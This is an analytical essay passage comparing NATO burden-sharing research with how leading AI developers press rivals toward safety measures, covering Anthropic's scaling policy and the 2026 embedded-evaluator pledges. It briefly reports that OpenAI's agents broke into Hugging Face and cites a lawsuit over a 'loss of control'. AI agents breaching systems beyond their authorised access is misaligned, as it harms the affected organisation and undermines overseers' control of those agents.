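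### Other ways to move a partner

A has several alternatives to a threat of withdrawal, and they differ in what they would cost the group if they failed.

| Instrument | What would make B pay 4 | If B still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Embarrassment that costs B more than 2.1 | Safety stays at 10 |
| Exclusion from a selective benefit | Loss of a benefit worth more than 2.1 to B | Safety stays at 10, unless the benefit itself made B safer |
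| Payment | More than 2.1 from A | Safety stays at 10 and A keeps its money |
| Leading by example | A wish to reciprocate worth more than 2.1 | Safety stays at 10 |
| Threat to withdraw | A belief that withdrawal is at least 28 percent likely | Safety falls to 4 if A carries out the threat |

Criticism is the easiest way to press a partner to do more. Blankenship (2024), in *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing*, judges from the research on military allies that naming and shaming is ineffective. A company that sells to worried hospitals might care more about its reputation than a finance ministry does, though this is a guess.

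Exclusion requires a *selective benefit*, an advantage that only contributing members receive and the group can withdraw. Early warning of a security flaw could be one. A loses little by withholding it, so B can easily believe the threat. But if B needs the warning to protect its models, withholding it hurts the people the coalition exists to protect.

Payment can secure the full agreement without a threat. Compared with A paying alone, the agreement leaves B worse off by 2.1 and C by 1.1, while A gains 4.7. A can compensate both and keep 1.5. The risk is that B and C learn to hold back until someone pays them.

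In the model, leading by example doesn't get B and C to contribute if the firms' contributions add up, because A's 10 units are what let them contribute nothing. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a two-person experiment testing a theory in which the first mover can contribute little and leave the other to make up the difference. As predicted, people contributed less in total when one moved first than when both moved together. But some second movers punished a stingy first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest, and first movers gave more than the theory predicted. A therefore shouldn't assume that B would contribute its 4 units if A walked out.

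Finally, A could leave without making a threat first. Blankenship compares conditional threats with retrenchment, his term for reducing the protection that allies receive. Retrenchment removes any doubt about whether the United States would follow through. He expects the two to be about equally effective in most cases, but acknowledges that there is little evidence comparing them directly.

The three-firm example shows why a coalition should be careful with that comparison. When A leaves for good, B's contribution rises from nothing to 4, but total safety falls by 60 percent. Anyone who counted only the partners' contributions would call this a success.

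A slow departure also gives partners a reason not to learn to manage without A, if they know A will leave as soon as they can. Blankenship therefore thinks a withdrawal has to be quick or firmly committed to, whereas a conditional threat has to come with a promise to stay if partners do more. Partners may still resist a conditional threat to discourage the next demand, because they know that circumstances will change and that A may ask for more. If A threatens too often and never leaves, they may start to treat every threat as a bluff.

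### Why the strongest member may not want others to do more

So far A has wanted the others to contribute as much as possible. Blankenship (2023) argues in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* that the United States has often wanted both to save its own resources and to keep influence over its allies, which comes partly from protecting them. An ally that can defend itself has less need to host American bases, join American sanctions or follow American foreign policy.

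France is Blankenship's example of a capable ally that was hard to influence. It had its own nuclear weapons and was some distance from the Soviet bloc. In the 1960s it left NATO's military command, kept forces in its African colonies against American advice, and put pressure on the dollar by converting its reserves into gold. American officials later called for a more self-reliant Europe, then wavered when Europeans proposed their own defence arrangements.

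The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, an extract from Blankenship's book, sets out three factors that decide how hard a *patron*, the strong protector in an alliance, will press an ally to contribute more. One is the ally's latent military power, roughly the strength it could build if it tried. The smallest allies have little to give and the largest might use their new strength to leave the alliance, so the patron mainly presses those of moderate size. Olson and Zeckhauser would see a large ally that spends little as a free-rider, while Blankenship would also ask whether the patron had ever really wanted it to spend more.

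The danger the allies face also matters. A dangerous enemy makes the patron want more help and makes allies more afraid of losing their protector. But it can also make leaving too risky for the patron, so allies stop believing its threat to leave. The patron has the most leverage over an ally that fears the enemy more than the patron does.

The last factor is the patron's own shortage of resources. A government with a strained budget needs more help, and its allies can see that it might have to cut back even if it doesn't want to. Blankenship (2024), in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma in U.S. Alliances*, describes how President Nixon assured European governments of his commitment to NATO while warning that Congress might force him to cut back. Because the threatened cuts would come from Congress, Nixon could warn of them without contradicting his own assurance.

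Blankenship's theory can explain both a patron that presses its allies and one that doesn't, so it is a useful guide only if someone assesses the three factors before knowing how the patron behaved. Otherwise, whenever an ally got away with paying little, it is easy to say that the patron valued its influence.

### The conditions among AI developers

These arguments give conditions under which a demand should work. They apply to AI developers only by analogy, since the evidence is about governments and people in laboratory games.

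| Condition | What would correspond to it among AI developers | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| The demand states a share that others can check | A percentage of computing power for safety tests, or a minimum testing period that an auditor confirms | Allies can compare defence spending as a share of national income; developers have no such common measure |
| The share is small enough for fairness to matter | A fee for shared testing tools | Goodwill is unlikely to cover a long delay to a company's main product |
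| Withdrawal would hurt the partner | Loss of security warnings, safety research or rented computing power | No developer guards another as an army guards an ally, and a partner can often buy or copy what it loses |
| The partner thinks withdrawal likely enough | A leader whose investors are visibly impatient with the cost of safety work | A leader may profit by withdrawing, so partners may expect it to do so whatever they pay |
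| The partner expects restraint if it complies | Written terms with an end date, and checks on the leader as well | The leader can win customers by breaking its word |
| The partner can contribute but can't easily leave | A mid-sized developer that relies on a leader's methods or a cloud company's servers | A company can walk away from a voluntary arrangement at little cost |
| The leader can live with less influence | Partners that hire their own safety researchers and write their own standards | A leading laboratory has far less influence over rivals to lose than the United States has over its allies |

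Governments and cloud suppliers fit Blankenship's idea of a patron better than a leading laboratory does. Cloud suppliers have customers who depend on them, and might prefer a developer that follows their safety rules to one that builds its own data centres and makes its own rules.

A leading laboratory might still strengthen its position by being able to find other partners. In *The Dynamics of Alliances in Anarchy*, Fang and Ramsay model allies that can look for partners outside the alliance, and find that this option reduces free-riding. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning could be such an option, since three companies that can work together have less need to tolerate a larger group whose other members do nothing. But Meta could form a rival group for the same reason, and then nobody's threat to leave would have much effect.

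Rivalry causes the largest mismatch because developers, unlike most allies, can gain from each other's losses. Suppose A's withdrawal would win it customers worth 3.2, all of them from B. After B has paid its 4, staying out is worth 17.1 to A and coming back is worth 17.0, so A's threat is now believable. The threat also hurts B more, so B gives in when the chance that A will carry it out is about 20 percent, instead of 28 percent.

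But A can still win the same customers after B complies. If B and C contribute their 6 units and A then contributes nothing, A gets 21.1, compared with 17.7 if it keeps its word. B therefore has good reason to expect A to break its word, and A's assurance means very little unless an outsider can enforce it. A might even withdraw without making any demand and say it was responding to free-riding.

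In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler model enemies who join forces against a common danger, and find that mistrust makes them free-ride less. The weaker ones commit a larger share of their resources than the stronger, the opposite of Olson's pattern. This makes sense for armies, because the same soldiers can fight the shared enemy and later guard against the ally. But an AI developer usually guards against a rival by building a better model, and the money for that may come out of safety.

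If a leading developer threatens to stop funding shared safety research, partners have much more reason to believe it than if it threatens to become careless with its own models. Cutting the funding carries little risk for the developer, but carelessness would endanger the developer as well as others, and it might lose staff and customers.

With a weakest-link good, even a believable threat can fail. Suppose all three firms are at C's limit of 2, and A threatens to drop to 1 unless C rises to 4. C ends up with −1.2 if it complies and −1.0 if it refuses and everyone falls to 1, so it refuses even when it is sure that A will follow through. A would then have to either back down or cut its own result from 4.9 to −1.0. Paying C to go up to 4 would cost A far less than carrying out the threat.

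## What happened when the United States pressed its allies to spend more

In late 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened Europe with "an agonizing reappraisal" of the American commitment if it did not do more to defend itself. President Kennedy later threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany unless it helped pay for them, according to The National Interest. As Schuessler and Shifrinson (2019) point out in *The Shadow of Exit from NATO*, Donald Trump was not the first president to put the commitment in doubt. No other dominant party has such a long record of asking its partners to carry more of a shared burden, and the partners' budgets show roughly how they responded.

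### Allied budgets from 1960 to 2012

American presidents complain about allied spending too regularly for a count of their complaints to explain much, so Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, looked for periods when allies had reason to think the United States might really leave. Long, costly wars make American voters tired of foreign commitments, and a weak economy leaves less money for those commitments. Neither makes an ally's enemies more dangerous, so Blankenship could study the fear of abandonment separately from the fear of attack.

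His sample covers American allies outside the Americas from 1960 to 2012, with one observation per ally per year. The results below come from the years up to 1989, when the patterns were strongest.

| Condition | Difference in allied military spending |
|---|---|
| Aftermath of a costly American war | Annual growth about 4 percentage points higher |
| American economic growth 1 point lower | Annual growth about 1 point higher |
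| Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan | Annual growth about 7 points lower |
| Allies most exposed to attack, compared with the least exposed | 92 percent more spending |
| Allies in places of special value to American strategy, compared with others | 24 percent less spending |

The estimates of growth control for the ally's economy, its spending in the previous year and how hostile the enemy was to the ally and the United States. Some versions also control for the ally's other rivalries and disputes. Blankenship finds that allies with larger economies did not devote a larger share of their output to defence, contrary to Olson and Zeckhauser's early NATO data.

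The fall in spending growth after Soviet invasions fits Blankenship's view that the United States can't credibly threaten to leave its allies when it is frightened, though the fall is surprising if danger drives spending. In *Protection's Price* (2020), he notes that American pressure worked better during the relaxed 1970s than in the tense early 1980s.

These results are less reliable than the sample size suggests. All the allies experienced the aftermath of the Vietnam War at the same time, so the 653 Cold War observations provide far fewer than 653 independent tests. Oil prices and inflation also jumped in the 1970s and could account for some of the pattern. The equations explain less than 7 percent of the variation in spending growth. Over the whole period to 2012, the estimated effect of a costly war's aftermath ranges from 2.7 to 4.4 points, depending on the controls, and the lower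 estimates aren't statistically significant.

*Protection's Price* uses another measure of American pressure from 1950 to 2010, bills in Congress to cut foreign commitments. Allies again tended to spend more when the pressure to withdraw was greater. The number of American troops in a country had no clear effect on its spending, perhaps because the United States sends troops to the allies that are already most worried. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) argue in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort* that an alliance reduces military spending only among members that receive signals of support.

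### Criticism without a threat

A president can also criticise an ally's budget without suggesting that the United States might leave. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared presidents' statements with NATO members' spending in each of the four categories the alliance tracks. They also considered whether outside threats, government budgets, economic growth and unemployment explained spending better than the statements did. They concluded that criticising allies' spending is at best ineffective and may reduce contributions in the long run.

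Presidents probably direct most of their criticism at governments already reluctant to spend, which would make criticism look less effective in this comparison than it is. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning messages at random. In one survey experiment in Poland and Germany, threats of abandonment increased public support for higher military spending, but naming and shaming did not. Assurances of protection did not reduce support. Public support may not result in larger defence budgets, but the finding agrees with Blankenship's historical evidence that fear of losing protection can lead allies to spend more.

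### West Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan both depended on American protection in the 1960s, but West Germany gave the United States much more of what it wanted. In agreements signed every two years from 1961 to 1967, it promised to buy about $1 billion of American military equipment to offset the cost of the American troops on its soil. During the negotiations, American officials often threatened to withdraw troops. According to *Protection's Price*, they also promised to keep at least six divisions there if West Germany complied.

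Pressure from Congress then made the threat more believable. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, repeatedly proposed cutting US troops in Europe, and in 1973 the Jackson-Nunn amendment made troop levels depend on allies offsetting the cost. West German military spending nearly doubled between 1970 and 1975, though inflation and a falling dollar may account for part of that increase.

Japan spent less than 0.9 percent of its GDP on defence for most of the 1960s. Sea separated it from its likely enemies, and most of its policymakers saw no serious threat to its territory. China's first nuclear test in 1964 worried them, but the United States assured them that American nuclear weapons protected Japan. Japan's location was also valuable to the United States, so an American threat to abandon Japan would have been hard to believe.

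Whether American pressure worked depended mainly on how much an ally feared being abandoned. West Germany bordered the Soviet bloc, and Blankenship observes that American officials had much more trouble persuading NATO members without such a border to spend more.

Japan's later behaviour suggests that the credibility of an American withdrawal mattered too. Japan's geography hadn't changed, but American troop numbers in East Asia fell after the late 1960s and Congress tried to restrict the use of force. Between 1967 and 1975 the Japanese defence budget rose from $5 billion to almost $15 billion. Japan's economy was also growing very fast, so the budget may not have taken a larger share of it.

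The prospect of an American withdrawal can be enough to make an ally spend more. Jimmy Carter promised during his election campaign to take American ground forces out of South Korea. Members of his administration and Congress stopped him, but the South Koreans had worried enough to increase their defence spending substantially, according to Blankenship.

### The 2 percent guideline and the 5 percent target

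After the Cold War, European governments had less to fear and cut their defence budgets. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calculated that NATO's 14 European members spent about $314 billion on defence in 1990, while its 26 European members were expected to spend only $227 billion in 2015. NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence, but it had little effect.

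After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO's leaders met in Wales and promised to "aim to move towards" spending 2 percent of GDP on defence within ten years. Of the 28 members, only the United States, Britain and Greece already spent that much, and the wording did not commit the other 25 to reaching it. The European Leadership Network's *The Wales Pledge Revisited* (2015) examined 14 allies' plans for the year after the pledge and found that six allies were cutting their defence spending, including two of the largest spenders in Europe.

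Trump called the alliance "obsolete" during his 2016 campaign. In May 2017 his aides indicated that he would endorse Article 5, the promise to defend any member that is attacked, in a speech at NATO headquarters, but he criticised the other leaders instead, according to ISSF (2021). Latvia reached the guideline of 2 percent of GDP in 2018 and Lithuania reached it in 2019, according to Fox Business' *How much are NATO member countries spending on defense?* Still, only seven of 30 members met the guideline in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to The Japan Times (2023). This count leaves out progress below the guideline, such as a country's rise from 1.1 to 1.8 percent.

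Euronews (2025) reports that the European members and Canada together spent 1.40 percent of their GDP on defence in 2014 and 1.99 percent in 2024, an average increase of 0.06 percentage points a year. If the estimate of 2.53 percent for 2026 holds, the increase from 2024 to 2026 will average about 0.27 points a year.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and hinted that the United States might leave NATO. That June, in The Hague, the alliance's members promised to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and 1.5 percent for related investments. Spain opted out, saying it could meet its military requirements with 2.1 percent.

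American pressure continued after the allies had agreed to this. In June 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that his country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether others met their targets, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*

In its annual report for 2025, NATO wrote that every ally had reported spending at least 2 percent. (Iceland has no armed forces and is exempt.) By July 2026, new figures for 2025 showed three allies below that level. RMF24's *Polska w czołówce, USA poniżej progu. Opublikowano dane o wydatkach w NATO* lists Albania at 1.48 percent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Czechia at 1.86, which leaves 28 of the 31 members with armed forces at or above the guideline. The table shows RMF24's figures for 2026.

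| Country | Core defence spending expected in 2026, as a share of GDP | Land border with Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33% | Yes |
| Estonia | 5.10% | Yes |
| Latvia | 4.92% | Yes |
| Poland | 4.68% | Yes |
| Greece | 3.65% | No |
| United States | 3.17% | No |
| Germany | 2.69% | No |
| Britain | 2.56% | No |
| France | 2.22% | No |
| Belgium | 2.00% | No |

The United States spends less than the 3.5 percent it asks of its allies, but it still pays a disproportionate share of the total. In 2025 it accounted for 52 percent of the members' combined GDP and 60 percent of their defence spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. Its share of the spending was about 15 percent above its share of income, compared with about 17 percent in Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960. The comparison is rough because the alliance now has more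 than twice as many members, but the imbalance looks similar.

### Separating pressure from danger

Allies have spent much more since 2022, and both Russia and the United States gave them reasons to. The two effects are hard to tell apart because an American threat to leave is more frightening when Russia is more dangerous. Budgets also take time to change, so an increase in 2025 may reflect a decision made in 2023.

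Allied spending outside the United States was already growing rapidly in 2024, before Trump returned to office, under Biden, who called American commitments "sacred". Euronews reported in August 2025 that this spending was expected to grow by 15.9 percent that year, slightly less than in 2024. (NATO later estimated about 20 percent for 2025.) The timing suggests that the war in Ukraine caused much of the early increase, though allies may also have been preparing for Trump's possible return.

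American officials pressed the whole alliance to spend more, but the four countries at the top of the table all border Russia. The threat from Russia explains that pattern better than American pressure alone. It isn't a complete explanation, because Finland and Norway also border Russia and neither is among the five countries expected to reach 3.5 percent in 2026.

Another approach is to compare NATO members with countries that faced the same danger but not the alliance's demands. *Pledge and Forget?* (Becker 2024) compares Denmark and Norway, which signed the 2014 pledge, with Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO. All four had reason to worry about Russia, so a larger rise in the two members' spending could be due to the pledge. Becker concludes that the pledge increased spending, particularly on modern equipment, because NATO lets its members influence one another's defence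 plans in public and in private.

The comparison covers only four countries, which started from different positions. Finland and Sweden had no promise of NATO protection and may already have been doing what they thought necessary. The comparison also can't separate the effect of American threats from the influence of the other allies. It does suggest that an agreed spending target can have some effect even when nobody enforces it.

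In *Setting Targets*, Poast, Becker and Haesebrouck ask why countries with different views of the danger agreed to the pledge and then largely complied. They borrow an explanation used for environmental agreements, based on how vulnerable each country is and how much compliance would cost it. On this view, some governments may have kept the pledge because it was in their own interest.

Researchers have also tried to isolate the effect of the American threat. A week before the US election of November 2024, a survey experiment randomly divided 2,973 adults in Britain, Germany and Sweden into three groups. One group read that Trump was likely to win and had said he would encourage Russia to attack allies that missed their spending target. Another read that Kamala Harris was likely to win and would stand by NATO. The third read nothing about the election. The threat from Russia was the same for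 all three groups, so it could not explain differences between their answers.

People who read the threat were about 3 points more willing, on a 100-point scale, to increase defence spending than those who read the assurance. The difference was nearly 6 points in Germany, but there was no clear difference in Britain. The experiment separates the effect of the threat from the effect of the danger, but not from the effect of people's feelings about Trump. It also measures what voters say after reading one paragraph, whereas governments have had years to get used to American threats.

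Blankenship's older results seem to conflict with the recent increases. Allied spending growth fell after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan but rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. One possible reason is that Ukraine is much closer to most of the allies. Another is that the allies trusted the United States to stay in the early 1980s, while many were less sure after 2022. If the second reason is right, danger and pressure worked together, and it may be a mistake to assign each a separate percentage of the increase.

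### What allies did besides spending more on defence

A spending target gives governments a reason to count more things as defence. NATO's agreed definition excludes civil defence and payments for war damage, among other things, but each ally's defence ministry reports its own figures. The 1.5 percent category is much looser. It includes cyber security, pipeline protection, and roads and bridges that can carry heavy military vehicles, according to Middle East Online's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada’s defence spending*. A government that was going to repair a motorway bridge anyway may be able to count part of the work.

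NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that 17 allies will meet the 1.5 percent guideline in 2026, but only five will meet the one for core defence. Relabelling could explain some of that gap, though many countries also have more infrastructure work to do than military equipment on order. Several governments, including those of Spain, Canada and Belgium, reported almost exactly 2 percent for 2025. This suggests that they treated the guideline as a ceiling, or at least managed their reported spending to reach it.

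Even real increases in spending can go to the wrong places. Since the 2014 pledge, NATO members other than the United States appear to have shifted money away from their navies. One explanation is that they were sure the United States would keep protecting the sea routes whatever they did. That would fit Blankenship's theory, because a threat to leave can't work for a task that the dominant party would carry out anyway.

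Pressure can also lead partners to build capabilities the dominant party doesn't want them to have. In the 1970s South Korea raised its defence budget to four times its 1965 level, but it also started a nuclear weapons programme. The United States had to use threats, assurances and pressure on foreign suppliers to restrain it.

Europe's joint defence projects caused a milder version of the same problem. In 2019 American officials complained that the European Union's rules for a new defence fund would limit outside companies' participation. The Trump administration, which wanted Europeans to spend more, threatened to restrict European arms firms' access to the American market. Some of the objection was commercial, but Blankenship thinks American officials also saw the projects as rivals to NATO.

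The effect of American pressure on allies' trust is harder to measure than its effect on their budgets. After Trump's 2017 speech, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said that Europeans should take their fate into their own hands. In the 2024 survey experiment, support for making national defence decisions without consulting other countries was about 4 points higher among people who read Trump's threat than among people who read nothing about the election. Those who read the threat were also less confident that NATO allies would defend them. A government that wants its partners to contribute more to a joint effort has reason to worry about these results, because the partners may spend the extra money on separate efforts.

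### Whether a share of income measures contribution

Critics have called the 2 percent guideline "ridiculous" and "pointless" since it was adopted. A country's defence spending can rise as a share of its economy without any improvement in its defence. If a country with an economy of 100 spends 1.9 on its armed forces and a recession shrinks the economy to 94, the share rises from 1.9 to just over 2 percent, and the country meets the guideline without spending more.

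Measuring spending as a share of income also doesn't show what the money buys. Two countries can each spend 2 percent, one on troops it can send to the Baltic within days and the other on a large army it never deploys. Greece's high spending doesn't necessarily help defend against Russia, just as Portugal's soldiers in Angola were not there to defend Europe. Defence-in-Depth's *Transatlantic Burden-Sharing* (2017) adds that contributions to an ongoing operation are easier to count than preparations for a possible war, which are hard to evaluate because success may mean that nothing happens.

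War on the Rocks published an article in favour of judging countries by defence spending as a share of GDP. Researchers can now estimate countries' military power from their major weapons, and that share predicts those estimates very well. It is also a simple, public figure, while governments generally don't publish detailed data on what their forces can do.

A measure may work less well once it becomes a target. A country can raise its reported defense spending as a share of GDP by relabeling bridges as defense, without adding any tanks. The dispute over how to measure contributions is also partly about who pays. Müllner (2026), in *Beyond “5% of GDP”*, notes that NATO's members have argued since the end of the Cold War about both how much each should contribute and how to measure it. Spain insisted that it could meet its military requirements by spending 2.1 percent of GDP. This was an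 argument about results, but that standard would also cost Spain less.

The share seems useful for identifying countries that do very little, but poor for ranking countries that all do something. The difference between Lithuania's 5.33 percent and Belgium's 2 percent is probably meaningful, but a difference as small as 2.0 versus 2.1 percent probably isn't.

### How far the record applies to AI companies

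Nobody could currently repeat Blankenship's study with AI developers. Six companies signed the Accord, so three years of data would provide only 18 observations, compared with his 653 from the Cold War alone. The companies also don't report safety spending under a common definition. His estimate of 4 extra points of growth is therefore no guide to how much more a company would spend if a leading laboratory or the White House threatened it.

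The cases are more useful for choosing what to ask about a company. A developer that expects an accident to ruin it is more like West Germany, and one that thinks the danger is remote is more like Japan in the 1960s. Pressure should work better on the worried developer. An outsider can partly judge a country's exposure from a map, but would have to judge a company's fear from things like its insurance, its legal exposure and how much its customers care.

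The 2014 pledge is somewhat encouraging for people who want AI companies to adopt a common spending target. If Becker is right, governments spent more because colleagues from other countries could see their plans and ask awkward questions. AI companies could publish the share of their computing power they use for safety tests and let other companies question it. But they would have at least as much reason as governments to relabel other spending as safety spending, since some research makes a model both safer and more capable. They might also refuse to show their plans to competitors, and competition law could limit what they may discuss.

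NATO's members could also raise their budgets gradually, by a few tenths of a percent of GDP each year, and a government that bought more tanks did not lose taxpayers to a neighbour that bought fewer. An AI company can raise its testing budget gradually too. But if safety requires it to hold back its best model for six months while a rival releases one, it takes most of the loss at once. The history of NATO's budgets does not show that pressure from a partner would be enough to make a company accept that loss.

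## What pressure from leading companies and the White House has changed

Anthropic has twice tried to influence its rivals by acting first, with a safety policy in 2023 and with outside evaluators in 2026. In September 2026 the White House tried to influence six companies at once by getting them to sign the Accord. Other companies did something similar after each attempt, but that alone is weak evidence that the pressure worked, because companies that face the same accidents, summits and lawsuits often act alike. Pressure has worked if a company took on a substantial burden that it probably would have avoided otherwise. A statement of agreement doesn't meet that standard, since making one is almost no burden.

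### The scaling policy of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of danger that a model might reach. Anthropic promised to have stronger safeguards ready before its models passed each level. It asked nothing of its rivals and could not make them follow, but it says that others adopted similar policies within months. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's policy, both tie safeguards to what a model can do.

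Governments were pressing for much the same thing at the time. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five others joined them in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November. OpenAI's reply described an early version of the framework it released in December. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before governments announced the Seoul commitments.

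The companies may also have learned from the same nonprofit, METR, which tests frontier models. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, helped Anthropic with its policy and recommended the idea to other developers.

Government pressure is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's own policy. In March 2023, four months before the first White House commitments, the company said it planned to make a promise of this kind.

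A deadline they had accepted seems to have moved the other companies when Anthropic's example had not. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI could have copied Anthropic's policy for well over a year, but all four published their frameworks in February 2025, within about a week of the French summit that the Seoul commitments had set as the deadline. Anthropic may deserve some of the credit for the deadline too, because the Seoul commitments, much like its policy, include danger thresholds and a promise to hold back a model that exceeds them. If so, Anthropic's example influenced the other companies mainly by giving governments something to ask for.

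None of this cost much. Writing a framework takes staff time, whereas a company that withholds a finished model to comply with one loses sales, and a company that sets its own thresholds may never have to withhold a model. Anthropic's example probably influenced what its rivals wrote, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published something without it, perhaps later and in a different form. The frameworks alone don't show that any of them gave up much for safety.

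### Recruits as messengers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this kind of influence is stronger than it looks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the strategy a "Race to the Top" and gives recruiting as an example. Many people have joined Anthropic because they liked one of its responsible practices, and when they accept the job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

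This gives Anthropic some leverage over its rivals without a threat, because they compete for the same researchers. If a practice helps a company hire them, the company gets a private benefit, like the extra customers that could lead C to pay for safety in the three-firm example.

Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread in this way or a company that adopted one, and a company can be interested in a practice without putting resources into it. thezvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. The method should also work best on practices visible from outside, because a recruit can easily tell whether a company publishes its safety tests but will struggle to find out whether it cut them short.

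Critics of the strategy mostly object to what Anthropic has to do to remain influential. Amodei agrees that there is a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. thezvi argues from this that Anthropic has less reason to race for first if it can set an example from second place. He also considers its safety standards far too low to justify the extra speed.

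*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on the practice.

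The dispute is about how much a careful developer's example makes its rivals safer and how much the added competition makes them hurry. To use invented numbers, suppose two developers each have a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a total of about 6 percent. A more careful developer with a 1 percent chance then enters the market, and its example leads the other two to cut their risk by a fifth, to 2.4 percent each. The total falls to about 5.8 percent. But if the extra competition also makes each rival hurry, raising its risk by a tenth to 2.64 percent, the total ends up at about 6.3 percent, and everyone would have been safer without the careful developer. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those sacrifices show that Anthropic bore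 a burden, but not that its rivals took on more of one.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about who should control the pace of AI. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

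On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, independent outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Amodei had no way to punish OpenAI for refusing, but he asked at a time when refusing would have looked bad. OpenAI had just had the industry's best-known security failure, and its closest rival was accepting the check.

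Google, Meta and xAI made a weaker promise when they signed the Accord later that month. The Accord commits each company to using an independent external auditor or evaluator, but an accounting firm that visits once a year might meet that requirement. It is unclear whether any of the three has promised more.

| Company | Promise about outside evaluators | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
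| Anthropic | Employee-like access, 12 September | Six METR staff inside the company since October; narrower access for others |
| OpenAI | To match Anthropic, 12 September | Agreements with four organisations, announced on 16 November, with narrower access than Altman promised |
| Google, Meta and xAI | An external auditor or evaluator, 29 September | A deadline of 31 December to hire one |

Anthropic came close to doing what it said it would. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or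 the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

The negotiations suggest that this was a burden for Anthropic, since companies rarely bargain hard over terms that are easy to accept. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The public pledge may have helped METR negotiate, because Anthropic would have been embarrassed if the evaluator it most wanted had withdrawn.

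It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, so Anthropic was extending an existing relationship. Anthropic also made the pledge before the White House produced the Accord. Pressure from its own staff may have played a part, since some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Soon afterwards, Fortune reported, the company said it would explain how it meant to contribute.

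OpenAI took longer and delivered less. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to, including time for a company to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models.

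Many researchers immediately said that this was far less than Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI described METR's assignment as less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

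thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run one, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He has since written that Anthropic's arrangement also falls short of full employee-like access. That seems fair if "employee-like" means everything an employee can see, though METR's position at Anthropic is a good deal closer to it than any assessor's at OpenAI.

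Several things other than Anthropic's example could explain why OpenAI acted at all. It had let outsiders in before the pledge, when two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach in the summer. When it announced the four assessors, it said that they also supported its commitments under the Accord. California sued OpenAI in the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The lawsuit is the least likely of these causes, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the date 13 November, a Friday, and OpenAI must have negotiated the terms before then. (ITPro also says OpenAI admits that political pressure forced its hand, but the sentence it quotes says only that the work supports the Accord.)

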